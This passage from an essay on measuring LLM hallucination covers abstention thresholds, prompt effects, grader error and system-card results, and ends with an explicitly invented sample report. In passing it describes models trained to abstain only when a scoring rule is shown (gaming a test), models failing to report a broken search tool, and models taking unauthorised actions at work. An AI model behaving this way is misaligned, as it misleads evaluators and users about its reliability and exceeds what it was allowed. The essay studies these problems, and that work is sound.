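The first and last rows used the same rule, so the model probably explains much of the difference between them. Moon also tested four of the small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas the leading models generally did. In three model families, the larger model also responded more to a supplied probability. But the model cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA with no stated penalty and answered nearly every question in RiskEval despite a severe one.

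The form of the task may account for that contrast. The RiskEval prompt asks the model for its best answer, which conflicts with an invitation to abstain. It also states only the penalty, so the model has to work out that losing 9 points for an error means answering only when it is more than 90% confident. A missing threshold can't be the only problem, since Moon's models were given the threshold and ignored it. The questions could also matter, because a model may treat a difficult exam problem as something to attempt and a stranger's year of birth as something it either knows or doesn't. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time on the same leading models.

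Telling a model to assess its confidence seems to help only if the model also compares that confidence with the threshold. RiskEval asks for a confidence level, and Wang and colleagues tried a version that told models to use it when deciding whether to abstain. The models' behaviour barely changed, but this version still asked for a best answer. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt puts the comparison last, just before the reply. They limited most models' replies to three tokens, so these models probably took the steps without writing them out.

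*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025), which Moon summarises, found that leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, though fewer than they should have. The models made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This fits Moon's finding that models apply a threshold better when no real question is present. Both results suggest that answering a question and deciding whether to answer it interfere with each other when a model does both at once.

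The way a prompt describes the incentive also matters. Moon reports that in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. The two can be mathematically equivalent, and when they are, a model that chose its answers by expected score would treat them alike. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with the two descriptions in a small test, so the leading models may be less sensitive to the difference. Moon's small models responded to almost any change of wording. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

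The best current explanation is that large, recent models can adjust their caution when the prompt states the threshold and says that abstaining is acceptable, but that they adjust too little. To test this, an evaluator could ask the four leading models the same SimpleQA questions with the RiskEval prompt and with Kalai and colleagues' rule, using the same penalties. A third prompt could test the confidence step by asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate messages.

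### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a threshold, a separate program can apply it, as TAPS does when it withholds doubtful answers. Moon asked each small model whether its own answer was true, and converted the probability it gave to "true" into an estimate of how often such answers were right. The program gave the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold, so raising the threshold could never make it answer more questions. It answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

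At the 50% threshold, this method scored about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the prompt with the "I abstain" line. The difference at 75% was too small to be sure of. At 90%, both methods did about as well as a program that never answers. There was little to gain at that threshold, because the small models' answers to most questions were either wrong or could not be identified as right.

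These results depend on having suitable questions with known answers to set up the program. When Moon set it up on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, it answered too often. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than abstaining from every question. When set up on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it abstained too often but still beat the prompt at a threshold of 50%. A law firm that set up such a program on well-known cases could expect it to answer too often on obscure ones.

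Developers can also try to train a model to follow the threshold in the prompt, but so far this has worked only partly. Moon describes two attempts from 2025 that used reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiayun Wu and colleagues, the trained model's decisions remained insensitive to the stated threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, by Mohamadi and colleagues, a single model trained with different penalties in the prompt responded only weakly to them. Models trained for one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they beat an external threshold. A developer could offer several such models, but the user would have to choose a model instead of stating a penalty.

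Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold, as intended, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. With training examples at four thresholds, the share of questions it answered fell steadily as the threshold rose, including at thresholds not used in training. This behavior was still fragile. When a request to reply in a few words came before the question, the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from about 5%.

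### Do users ever state a threshold?

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question. They also grant that a closed-rubric test with different penalties for different questions could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which an open-rubric test can't. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous.

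They reply that the harm of an error depends on the situation and on whom you ask, so people would find it hard to agree on the scores in such a test. If an examiner sets the penalty too low or too high without stating it, an overconfident or overcautious model will beat one that expresses its uncertainty appropriately. Stating the rule makes the test fair. It also lets a model distinguish an exam, where guessing can raise the score, from other situations, as students do. They argue that under the usual closed accuracy tests, models always act as if they are taking an exam.

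This is a good defence of scoring with open rubrics, but it doesn't show that a model that scores well on them will be more honest with ordinary users. A developer could train a model to abstain correctly whenever a scoring rule follows the question and to guess the rest of the time. The model would score very well on open rubrics, but a user who simply asked for a date would see no benefit. Moon's trained model stopped abstaining after a harmless request for brevity, which suggests that this worry is not just theoretical. Evaluators therefore also need the closed-rubric counts, which measure how the model behaves when users give no special instructions.

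The objection is weaker for a business. A law firm or a software company can add a scoring rule to the instructions that its product sends with every question, so users never have to think about thresholds. Before relying on the rule, the company should test it on a sample of its own past questions at two or three thresholds. If the model declines to answer the same number of questions each time, the stated threshold isn't controlling when it declines.

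## What ordinary instructions change

Most people who want a chatbot to be careful type "only answer if you are sure" or "don't make things up" rather than state a confidence threshold. Requests that seem unrelated to caution, such as "be brief" or "give sources", can also affect how often the model states falsehoods. Without a threshold, an evaluator can't say exactly when the model should have abstained, but can compare its answers with and without the request.

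### A paired test

A lawyer might want to know whether it helps to add "cite only cases you are sure exist" to her questions. To test this, an evaluator first collects questions like hers, including some that have no good answer, such as points that no court has decided. The set must also include answerable questions, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the unanswerable ones. The evaluator then asks the model every question twice without the instruction, in separate conversations. Answers vary between attempts, so the difference between these two runs shows how much of any later change could be chance. In a third run, the evaluator adds the instruction and changes nothing else.

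Evaluators should try several ways of asking for caution and report the range of results, because Moon's models abstained far more under one paraphrase of a rule than under another. They should also test the opposite instruction, such as "give me your best guess", because a user looking for leads may want less caution than the model shows by default. Some of the questions should come several turns after the instruction, since a lawyer who asks for real cases at the start of a long conversation will expect the model to still follow that request an hour later.

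For each question, the evaluator records how the outcome changed. The instruction helps when a wrong answer becomes a right one or an abstention, and does harm when a right answer is lost. Reporting that the instruction removed 20 wrong answers and four right ones is far more useful to the lawyer than reporting that it halved hallucinations.

Testing the effect of "Are you sure?" needs a slightly different design, because the model has already answered. The evaluator has to ask the question after both right and wrong answers. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right. If it corrects eight of its 30 wrong answers when challenged but abandons 14 of its right ones, it ends with 64. An evaluator who challenged only the wrong answers would conclude that the question helps. A second set of conversations with a neutral follow-up, such as "please answer again", would show whether the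 changes came from the challenge or just from answering a second time.

### Three results that look alike

An instruction can reduce the number of plainly stated falsehoods in three ways, some more useful than others. In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions with no special instruction, then under each of three instructions with different effects.

| | Right, stated plainly | Right, hedged | Wrong, stated plainly | Wrong, hedged | Abstained |
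|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer false claims | 56 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| Same claims, more hedging | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Fewer answers of any kind | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

An evaluator who counted only falsehoods stated without a hedge would report the same 50% reduction for all three instructions. In the second row, the model avoids 20 wrong answers by abstaining and loses four right ones. In the third row, it makes every claim it made before but adds "probably" to half of them. In the last row, it declines half of the questions whether or not it knows the answer, and 40% of its remaining answers are still wrong.

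Hedging is useful when it shows the reader which answers are more likely to be wrong. In the table, hedged and plain answers are both right 60% of the time, so the hedges don't help the reader decide which answers to check. If the model had hedged only its 40 wrong answers, the reader would have known exactly which ones to check. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often hedged and plain answers are right.

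Abstentions also differ in quality. Robertson and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of their questions and GPT-OSS-20B declined 56%. They recommend "constructive abstention", in which the model suggests where the user could find reliable information. A lawyer, for example, would find the name of a suitable database more useful than a bare "I don't know".

### Being brief, and sounding certain

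Users often ask for short answers and confidently state false beliefs. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of both habits on 17 models in English, French and Spanish. This first version of the benchmark, from the AI testing company Giskard, left out reasoning models.

In the brevity test, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%, when the prompt asked for a short answer. The questions came from satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. The paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two governments. Four prompt wordings asked for a short answer, and four others gave a neutral instruction or none. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude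 3.5 Sonnet) also graded the replies, voting on whether each had presented the satire as fact.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. This is plausible, since an answer that accepts the claim can be one word, while explaining why it is false takes a sentence. If they are right, brevity should do less harm when the question contains no false assumption. A small experiment in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B attempted mathematical problems with instructions either to show its steps or to give only the final answer, as briefly as possible. Out of 24 attempts, the model got one more answer right with the brief instruction at medium reasoning effort and two fewer at high effort, which is no clear difference.

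To test the second habit, Le Jeune and colleagues presented claims from pseudoscience, urban legends and conspiracy theories in different tones, such as unsure ("Could it be true that...") and very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%.

However, all of the unsure prompts ask for the model's view, while several of the very confident ones only state the claim. Some of the effect may therefore come from the missing question rather than the user's certainty. In either case, the practical advice is for a lawyer to ask the model whether a court held something rather than assert that it did.

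The models that failed one test were often not the ones that failed the other:

| | Worse when the prompt asked for brevity | No significant effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Worse when the user sounded confident | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (0324) | GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3 |
| No significant effect of confidence | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

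All three Claude models performed about as well when users sounded confident, but worse when the models had to be brief. A buyer can't infer how a model will respond to one kind of request from how it responds to another.

The statistical test treats the 446 prompts that asked for brevity and the 430 that didn't as separate samples, rather than pairing the two versions of each question. The graders also count it as a success if the model says it doesn't know of the event or declines to discuss the claim, so the results measure how often models go along with falsehoods but not how many useful answers they withhold.

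Giskard released a second version of the benchmark in December 2025 that includes reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)* (Combessie, 2025). Giskard (2025) reports that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor of 18 months earlier. Another account of the results, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that more capable models are safer on misinformation. Both statements can be true if large models do better than small ones but the largest have stopped improving. Neither finding shows whether asking for brevity still makes the newer models worse. Testing that would require repeating the comparison between prompts that ask for short answers and neutral prompts.

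### Asking for caution

A user or a company can also ask a model directly to be cautious. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Without special instructions, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B on only 46%.

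The researchers then added a system prompt, which is text that precedes the conversation. In it, they instructed the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made a false assumption. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have.

Kirichenko and colleagues found no significant loss of precision, which is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. This is reassuring, but precision can hold steady even as a model declines more answerable questions. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones. Without the prompt, it declines 50 unanswerable questions and five answerable ones. With the prompt, it declines 90 and nine. Precision is 91% both times, but needless abstentions nearly double. The additional appropriate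 abstentions may well be worth this, but users should know about the trade.

Some of the improvement may also be hedging, because the benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it contains enough caveats or answers an ambiguous question under each possible reading. Hedging probably doesn't explain all of it, since the prompt asked for the words "I don't know". The prompt also gave the date of the model's latest information and told it not to offer personal opinions, among other things, so the experiment can't show which sentences worked.

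A prompt like this might work by getting the model to state doubts it would otherwise leave out of its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. But when they counted those doubts as abstentions, precision fell, especially for s1, a model whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of the doubts are apparently stylistic. The researchers also expect that a prompt will not fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

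Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, which is close to "use only this document". The study counted the good answers lost as well as the bad ones avoided, and it defined a hallucination as an answer that the supplied text does not support. Only ten of the 50 questions could be answered from the supplied text. In the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the user demanded a confident answer that nothing supported.

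| | Hallucinations without the instruction | Hallucinations with it | Answerable questions declined with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 |

The instruction was effective. For GPT-4o mini, it removed 19 unsupported answers and one good one. Hintsanen reports the loss as 10% of answerable questions, but there were only ten such questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The study also tested only one wording on three old models.

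The test also makes the instruction look more useful than it would be where most questions have answers, because four-fifths of the test questions had none. Suppose a firm's lawyers ask 100 questions and the documents contain answers to 90 of them. At the same rates, the instruction would prevent about five unsupported answers but also lose nine good ones.

In a second test, Hintsanen asked 100 questions from TruthfulQA without supplying any text. Given the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined every question, while GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62. The test counted any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one based on training data. This scoring suits a lawyer who wants only what is in the file, but a user who wanted facts about the world would have lost every correct answer GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could give. Evaluators should therefore test "use only this document" and "only answer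 if you are sure" as separate instructions.

Hintsanen also combined the instruction with a filter that blocks weakly supported answers. The filter computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three attempts, P is the similarity of the answers when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the text. It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. When two sources conflicted, this missed seven of ten errors by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because the model picked one source and repeated it consistently.

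Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the filter is enough alone. But on the 50 questions, the instruction alone did as well as the combination for the two better models. The combination helped GPT-3.5 Turbo by one question in 50, and by much more when there was no text. Without text, C is always zero, so A and P must total at least 1.35 out of a possible 2, which makes the filter strict by design. The combination also takes about 22 model calls per question.

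### Praise and requests for sources

Telling a model what the user values may change its answers. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematical problems with prompts that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. At medium reasoning effort, accuracy was the same with both kinds of prompt. At high effort, the model got 19 of 24 right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence, a difference that could easily be chance.

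The study puts more weight on confident errors, which are wrong answers with no refusal or hedging word. The model made eight when the prompt praised confidence and four when it praised caution. If both counts come from the high-effort runs, the model avoided three of the four errors by answering correctly and only one by hedging a wrong answer.

It is unclear whether a user would have seen the hedge. According to the study, every reply under the cautious prompt was just a number, so it couldn't have contained a word like "probably". The program that looked for such words may have found them in the model's reasoning.

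The same study tested requests for sources, with 20 questions in each condition. The strict prompt required exactly three DOIs, the permanent identifiers of published articles, while the lenient one allowed fewer or an admission of uncertainty. Under the strict prompt, the model supplied exactly three DOIs 35% of the time at medium effort and 25% at high effort, and many replies contained hedges or no DOIs. Under the lenient prompt, the model gave no DOI and said it was uncertain in nearly three-quarters of its replies.

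Ahmed and colleagues call this systematic avoidance, which seems harsh, since the model had no search tool and declining was often the best thing it could do. Their program checked only that a string looked like a DOI, not that the article existed, so the study doesn't show how many references were invented. Still, a demand for a fixed number of sources doesn't allow the model to supply fewer. A lawyer, for example, would do better to ask for any relevant cases and say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

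These experiments all used models released before 2026, so it is still uncertain how much a plain request for caution or brevity changes the behavior of the leading models of 2026. The large effect of an explicit rule on GPT-5-mini doesn't settle the question, because that rule told the model never to abstain.

### Users who want invention, and companies that set the rules

A novelist writing a thriller may want a model to invent a court decision with a convincing name, court and year. A lawyer who cited the same invented case could be fined. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of questions about counterfactual scenarios because it was unclear whether a model should abstain or give a speculative or creative answer. The graders in Le Jeune and colleagues' benchmark accept a made-up answer about the first canine president of the United States if the reply makes clear that the question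 is satirical.

A paired test should include some requests for fiction with the cautious instruction still in place. Factual questions alone won't show whether "don't make things up" stops the model from naming a character. The evaluator should also ask a factual question after the story to check that the model has stopped inventing.

Operators, the companies that build products on models, often give instructions as well as users, in a system prompt that users normally don't see. Developers generally train models to put the operator's instructions first when they conflict with the user's. Kirichenko and colleagues put their request for caution in a system prompt, and Le Jeune and colleagues did the same with their requests for brevity, so these experiments show what operators can change. The same words from a user might have a weaker effect, particularly if the operator has asked for something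 else.

An operator's cautious system prompt can protect users who ask for more certainty than the evidence supports. Ten of Hintsanen's questions called for a confident answer without any evidence for one. GPT-4o mini gave an unsupported answer to five of them without the cautious system prompt and to none with it. But a company that asks for short replies to save money may accidentally make its product more likely to repeat falsehoods, and the customer has no way of knowing why. An evaluator can check for this by running four versions of the test, with and without the operator's request for brevity and with and without the user's request for care.

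### Who should have to ask?

Relying on users to steer a model can seem to make customers responsible for a defect in the product. Many people will never ask for caution, especially if they don't suspect an error, and others will unknowingly increase the risk by asking for a short answer. Developers can also deal with some of these problems themselves. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* reports that Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Llama resisted false claims stated confidently, and infers that training can address the problem.

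On the other hand, sometimes only the user knows how much an error would matter. A lawyer might ask the same question on Monday, when she wants every possible lead, and on Friday, when she is preparing a filing and wants nothing doubtful in it. No single default would suit her both times. Users may also have information that training can't supply, such as a dog's weight.

Both arguments are right, but about different behaviour. Nobody who asks for a short answer wants a false one, and few people who mention a mistaken belief want the model to confirm it. If a request for brevity raises the error rate, that is a defect for the developer to fix. But sensible users will differ on how sure the model should be before it answers, so it is good if instructions have a strong effect on that.

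Developers still have to choose how the model behaves when the user doesn't say whether to guess. They should probably lean towards caution, because users can see when the model abstains and ask for a guess, but they often can't tell when a confident answer is false. This works only if the model guesses on request and doesn't abstain so often that users regularly have to ask twice.

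## How reliable the grading is, and what a full report would contain

Every error rate depends on a person or program to judge which answers are wrong. Both make mistakes, and a confident false answer can fool them as easily as it can fool a user. Their mistakes can make the reported rate several times higher, so an evaluator has to test the grader as well as the model.

### How graders mark an answer

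For a short factual question, the evaluator writes a reference answer beforehand, and a grader decides whether the model's reply matches it. The grader is usually another language model, because a program that only compared the wording would reject "the sixteenth president" when the reference answer was "Abraham Lincoln". This method is cheap to run, but it can misgrade replies when the reference answer is mistaken or out of date.

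Long answers need more steps. A grader can split the text into separate claims, turn each into a search query and check whether the results support it. If the model was given a source text, the grader compares each sentence with that text instead. For medical advice, evaluators often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A model grader decides which points apply and adds up the marks.

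Human judges are the usual standard for testing these methods, but they make mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 people to compare models' answers with supplied documents, sentence by sentence. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six opinions on each answer.

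### How a 5% error rate becomes 9.25%

Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong, a true error rate of 5%. The grader catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the right ones.

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 90 | 10 |
| 1,900 right answers | 95 | 1,805 |

The grader flags 185 answers and reports an error rate of 9.25%. More than half of the flagged answers are right, because there were 19 times as many right answers to make mistakes about. In general, the reported rate is

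R = s × e + f × (1 − e)

where e is the true error rate, s is the share of wrong answers the grader catches and f is the share of right answers it flags. An evaluator who knows s and f can recover the true rate:

e = (R − f) / (s − f)

The corrected error rate here is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5%. Without the correction, improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version of the model made half as many errors, the reported rate would fall only from 9.25% to about 7.1%.

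The correction needs a good estimate of f. Suppose people check 200 right answers and find that the grader flagged ten of them. The estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, so the corrected error rate could be anything from 0.3% to 7.5%. Evaluators can often do better by having people check all 185 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the grader missed.

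A grader's error rate can also differ between models. If it wrongly flags 3% of one model's right answers and 7% of another's, perhaps because the second model's answers are longer, two models with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have rates of about 7% and 11%. Evaluators comparing models therefore have to check the grader on answers from each one.

### Answers based on a document

In 2024, automatic graders did little better than chance on difficult summaries. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten models, using only passages for which five hallucination detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Human annotators then decided what was unsupported. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) of about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection explains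 much of the low score, since detectors that disagree can't all be right, and Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply only to hard cases.

Their more lasting finding is that people disagree about which unsupported statements matter. Annotators could label a passage "benign" if it was unsupported but acceptable to a reader, for instance because it was common knowledge, or "questionable" if people might reasonably differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate was 49% counting only clear and unwelcome cases, 62% after adding the questionable ones, and 84% after adding the benign ones too. Its rank among the ten models fell from fourth to joint seventh.

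Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the annotators had discussed their differences, agreement was 0.748 for clear cases and 0.58 when the questionable category was included. When they worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0.

Later detectors still struggle with errors that models make naturally. Chen and colleagues tested several on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, and on three older ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. A specially trained detector scored 0.996 on an older benchmark whose false answers a model had written on request, but no detector reached 0.7 on natural errors. A grader that does well on deliberate errors may therefore do much worse in practice.

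Results from TRIVIA+ show how much this can distort an error rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but only 60% of its flags were correct. About 35% of the answers in the benchmark were unfaithful, so it must have flagged roughly 29% of the faithful ones. At those rates, it would report a hallucination rate of 32% for a model whose true rate was 5%. TRIVIA+ is harder than most tests, because Chen and colleagues looked for questions likely to produce hallucinations. But grading also gets harder as documents get longer. The judge's F1 score fell from 0.71 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and most court decisions are much longer than that.

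Comparing one model grader with another can hide these errors. Chen and colleagues tested a model grader that had seen a few marked examples. It appeared to be 93% accurate when they used another language model's labels as the answer key, but was 74% accurate against the human labels. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a test of hallucination detectors should have. It should contain natural hallucinations, labels checked by people, long documents, and training labels with realistic mistakes. It should also cover both contradicted and unverifiable claims, several models, and several subjects. None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed had all seven. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, does, but this is less impressive because they also wrote the list. Natural hallucinations and human labels matter most to someone who only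 wants to know whether to trust a published hallucination rate.

### Medical answers and the limits of a rubric

A rubric can reward what an answer gets right without penalising a dangerous mistake in it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. A grader then scored the original and altered versions with the same rubric. To check that the errors mattered, 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

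The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, the original won 59.9% of comparisons with the damaged version when each tie counted as half a win, so it won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. It won most comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that affected scores least, although the reviewers agreed strongly that such errors could change treatment.

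Rubrics can miss false statements because nobody can list every one a model might make. For example, a rubric might award points for recommending paracetamol and for advising a follow-up visit, and an answer that gives a hundred times the right dose can still earn points for both. Switching to other grader models didn't change the overall result, so the missing criteria were a bigger problem than careless grading.

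Farrow and colleagues tried two fixes. When they added the types of error to the rubric, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence but also rejected genuine studies, especially ones published after its training data ended. They then searched for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that had tied. This method flagged the planted error in about 78% of cases, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been real errors by o3. Without that check, f can't be calculated, and the search method can't yet provide a trustworthy error rate.

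Length is another problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria and the rubric may not penalise its extra mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length. GPT-5.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-6 Astra before the adjustment (58.4 to 56.9) but lower after it (56.5 to 58.3).

OpenAI also recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, because gains on it predicted gains on other tests. Farrow and colleagues found that this version barely distinguished the original answers from the damaged ones. These findings are compatible because a test can show which model gives better advice overall and still be useless for counting false statements.

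### Experts from the beginning

Experts may need to be involved before the answers are marked. For *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025), Norman, Rivera and Hughes wrote 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions and answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves, then asked a physician for plausible diagnoses. They say they learned "the hard way" that experts have to take part from the start.

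One of the medical questions describes joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers, and asks whether the user has psoriatic arthritis. A doctor would want to examine the patient first. If the evaluator expects a diagnosis, the test may reward a model for guessing. Similarly, a lawyer could spot a question whose answer depends on an unstated jurisdiction.

Norman and colleagues also want tests to be open, so that anyone can inspect the questions, code and scores, and repeatable, so that developers can run them privately while building a model. These requirements are sensible, but their definition of hallucination causes problems because it covers any unhedged statement that an expert judges incoherent, false or unverified. A true sentence without a source would count as a hallucination, and a false diagnosis might not if the model added that the user should consult a doctor.

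Expertise doesn't guarantee a good test either. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but most planted errors left its scores unchanged. Experts can make sure the questions are sensible, but someone still has to check the facts in each answer.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI tests Astra on anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often Astra's new reply contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

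This test uses real questions, but it has two weaknesses. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, Sol is being tested on questions it already got wrong, and an equally good model with different weak points would appear better. The two measures also don't count abstentions, so a model could do better on both by declining more questions.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI tests whether a model reports that its search tool isn't working. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also compares how often models took harmful or unauthorised actions at work, with and without an instruction about when to ask for permission. The instruction cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. The same design would work for hallucinations, with "only answer if you are sure" as the instruction.

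Anthropic has published the counts that OpenAI's hallucination test lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026. The card gives the shares of right, wrong and unsure answers without web search. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, leaving 27.0% wrong. Excluding the unsure responses, about 31% of its answers were wrong. The card also includes the 12-language test and questions with false premises.

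Some of the most useful information is qualitative. For example, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Scientific teams in the trial used a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which cited papers "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated how new its ideas were. But without a count of these errors, a reader can't tell whether the next model makes fewer of them.

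Google has published less, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review that compares the two companies' documents, thezvi complains that Google described many tests without giving the results, and notes that Anthropic's 150-page card sometimes did the same. This criticism applies to the documents in general, not just their coverage of hallucination.

The published tests are most useful for learning when errors occur. They are much less useful for learning why, because a lower error rate could come from more knowledge, better use of search or more abstention. Comparing Sol with Astra also doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. None of the hallucination results described here shows what happens when a user asks for more caution or for a best guess.

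### A sample report for an imaginary model

The model and every figure in this sample are invented. A developer tests Model M on 2,000 legal questions written by lawyers: 1,200 on well-known points, 600 on obscure ones and 200 on points that no court has decided. The only right response to the last group is to abstain or explain that no court has decided the point. An answer is wrong if it states a falsehood about the law. The prompt includes no scoring rule except where noted in the table.

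Rates by condition, as a percentage of questions except in the last column:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, no search | 84 | 6 | 10 | 7% |
| Well-known, search | 90 | 4 | 6 | 4% |
| Obscure, no search | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| Obscure, search | 58 | 12 | 30 | 17% |
| Undecided, no search | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100% |
| Undecided, search | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100% |
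| All questions, search | 71.4 | 8.0 | 20.6 | 10% |

Probable causes of the 160 wrong answers given with search:

| Test | Result | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the court's decision (120 answerable questions) | 78 become right | Search failed to find a decision the model needed |
| Same test | 34 stay wrong | The model misreads the text |
| Reword the question three times (same 120) | 21 become right at least once | Unreliable retrieval of known facts or sources |
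| State a penalty of 3 points for errors (all 160) | 56 become abstentions | The model had been guessing |

The results overlap because an error can have several causes.

Risk at different levels of coverage, with and without two preventive measures:

| Coverage | No search | Search | Search and agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 20.8% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

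In the first two columns of results, the developer withholds the answers in which the model states the least confidence. The filter instead runs each question through the model five times and withholds the answers that vary most.

Response to instructions, with search on, as a percentage of questions:

| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| None, second run | 71.1 | 8.2 | 20.7 |
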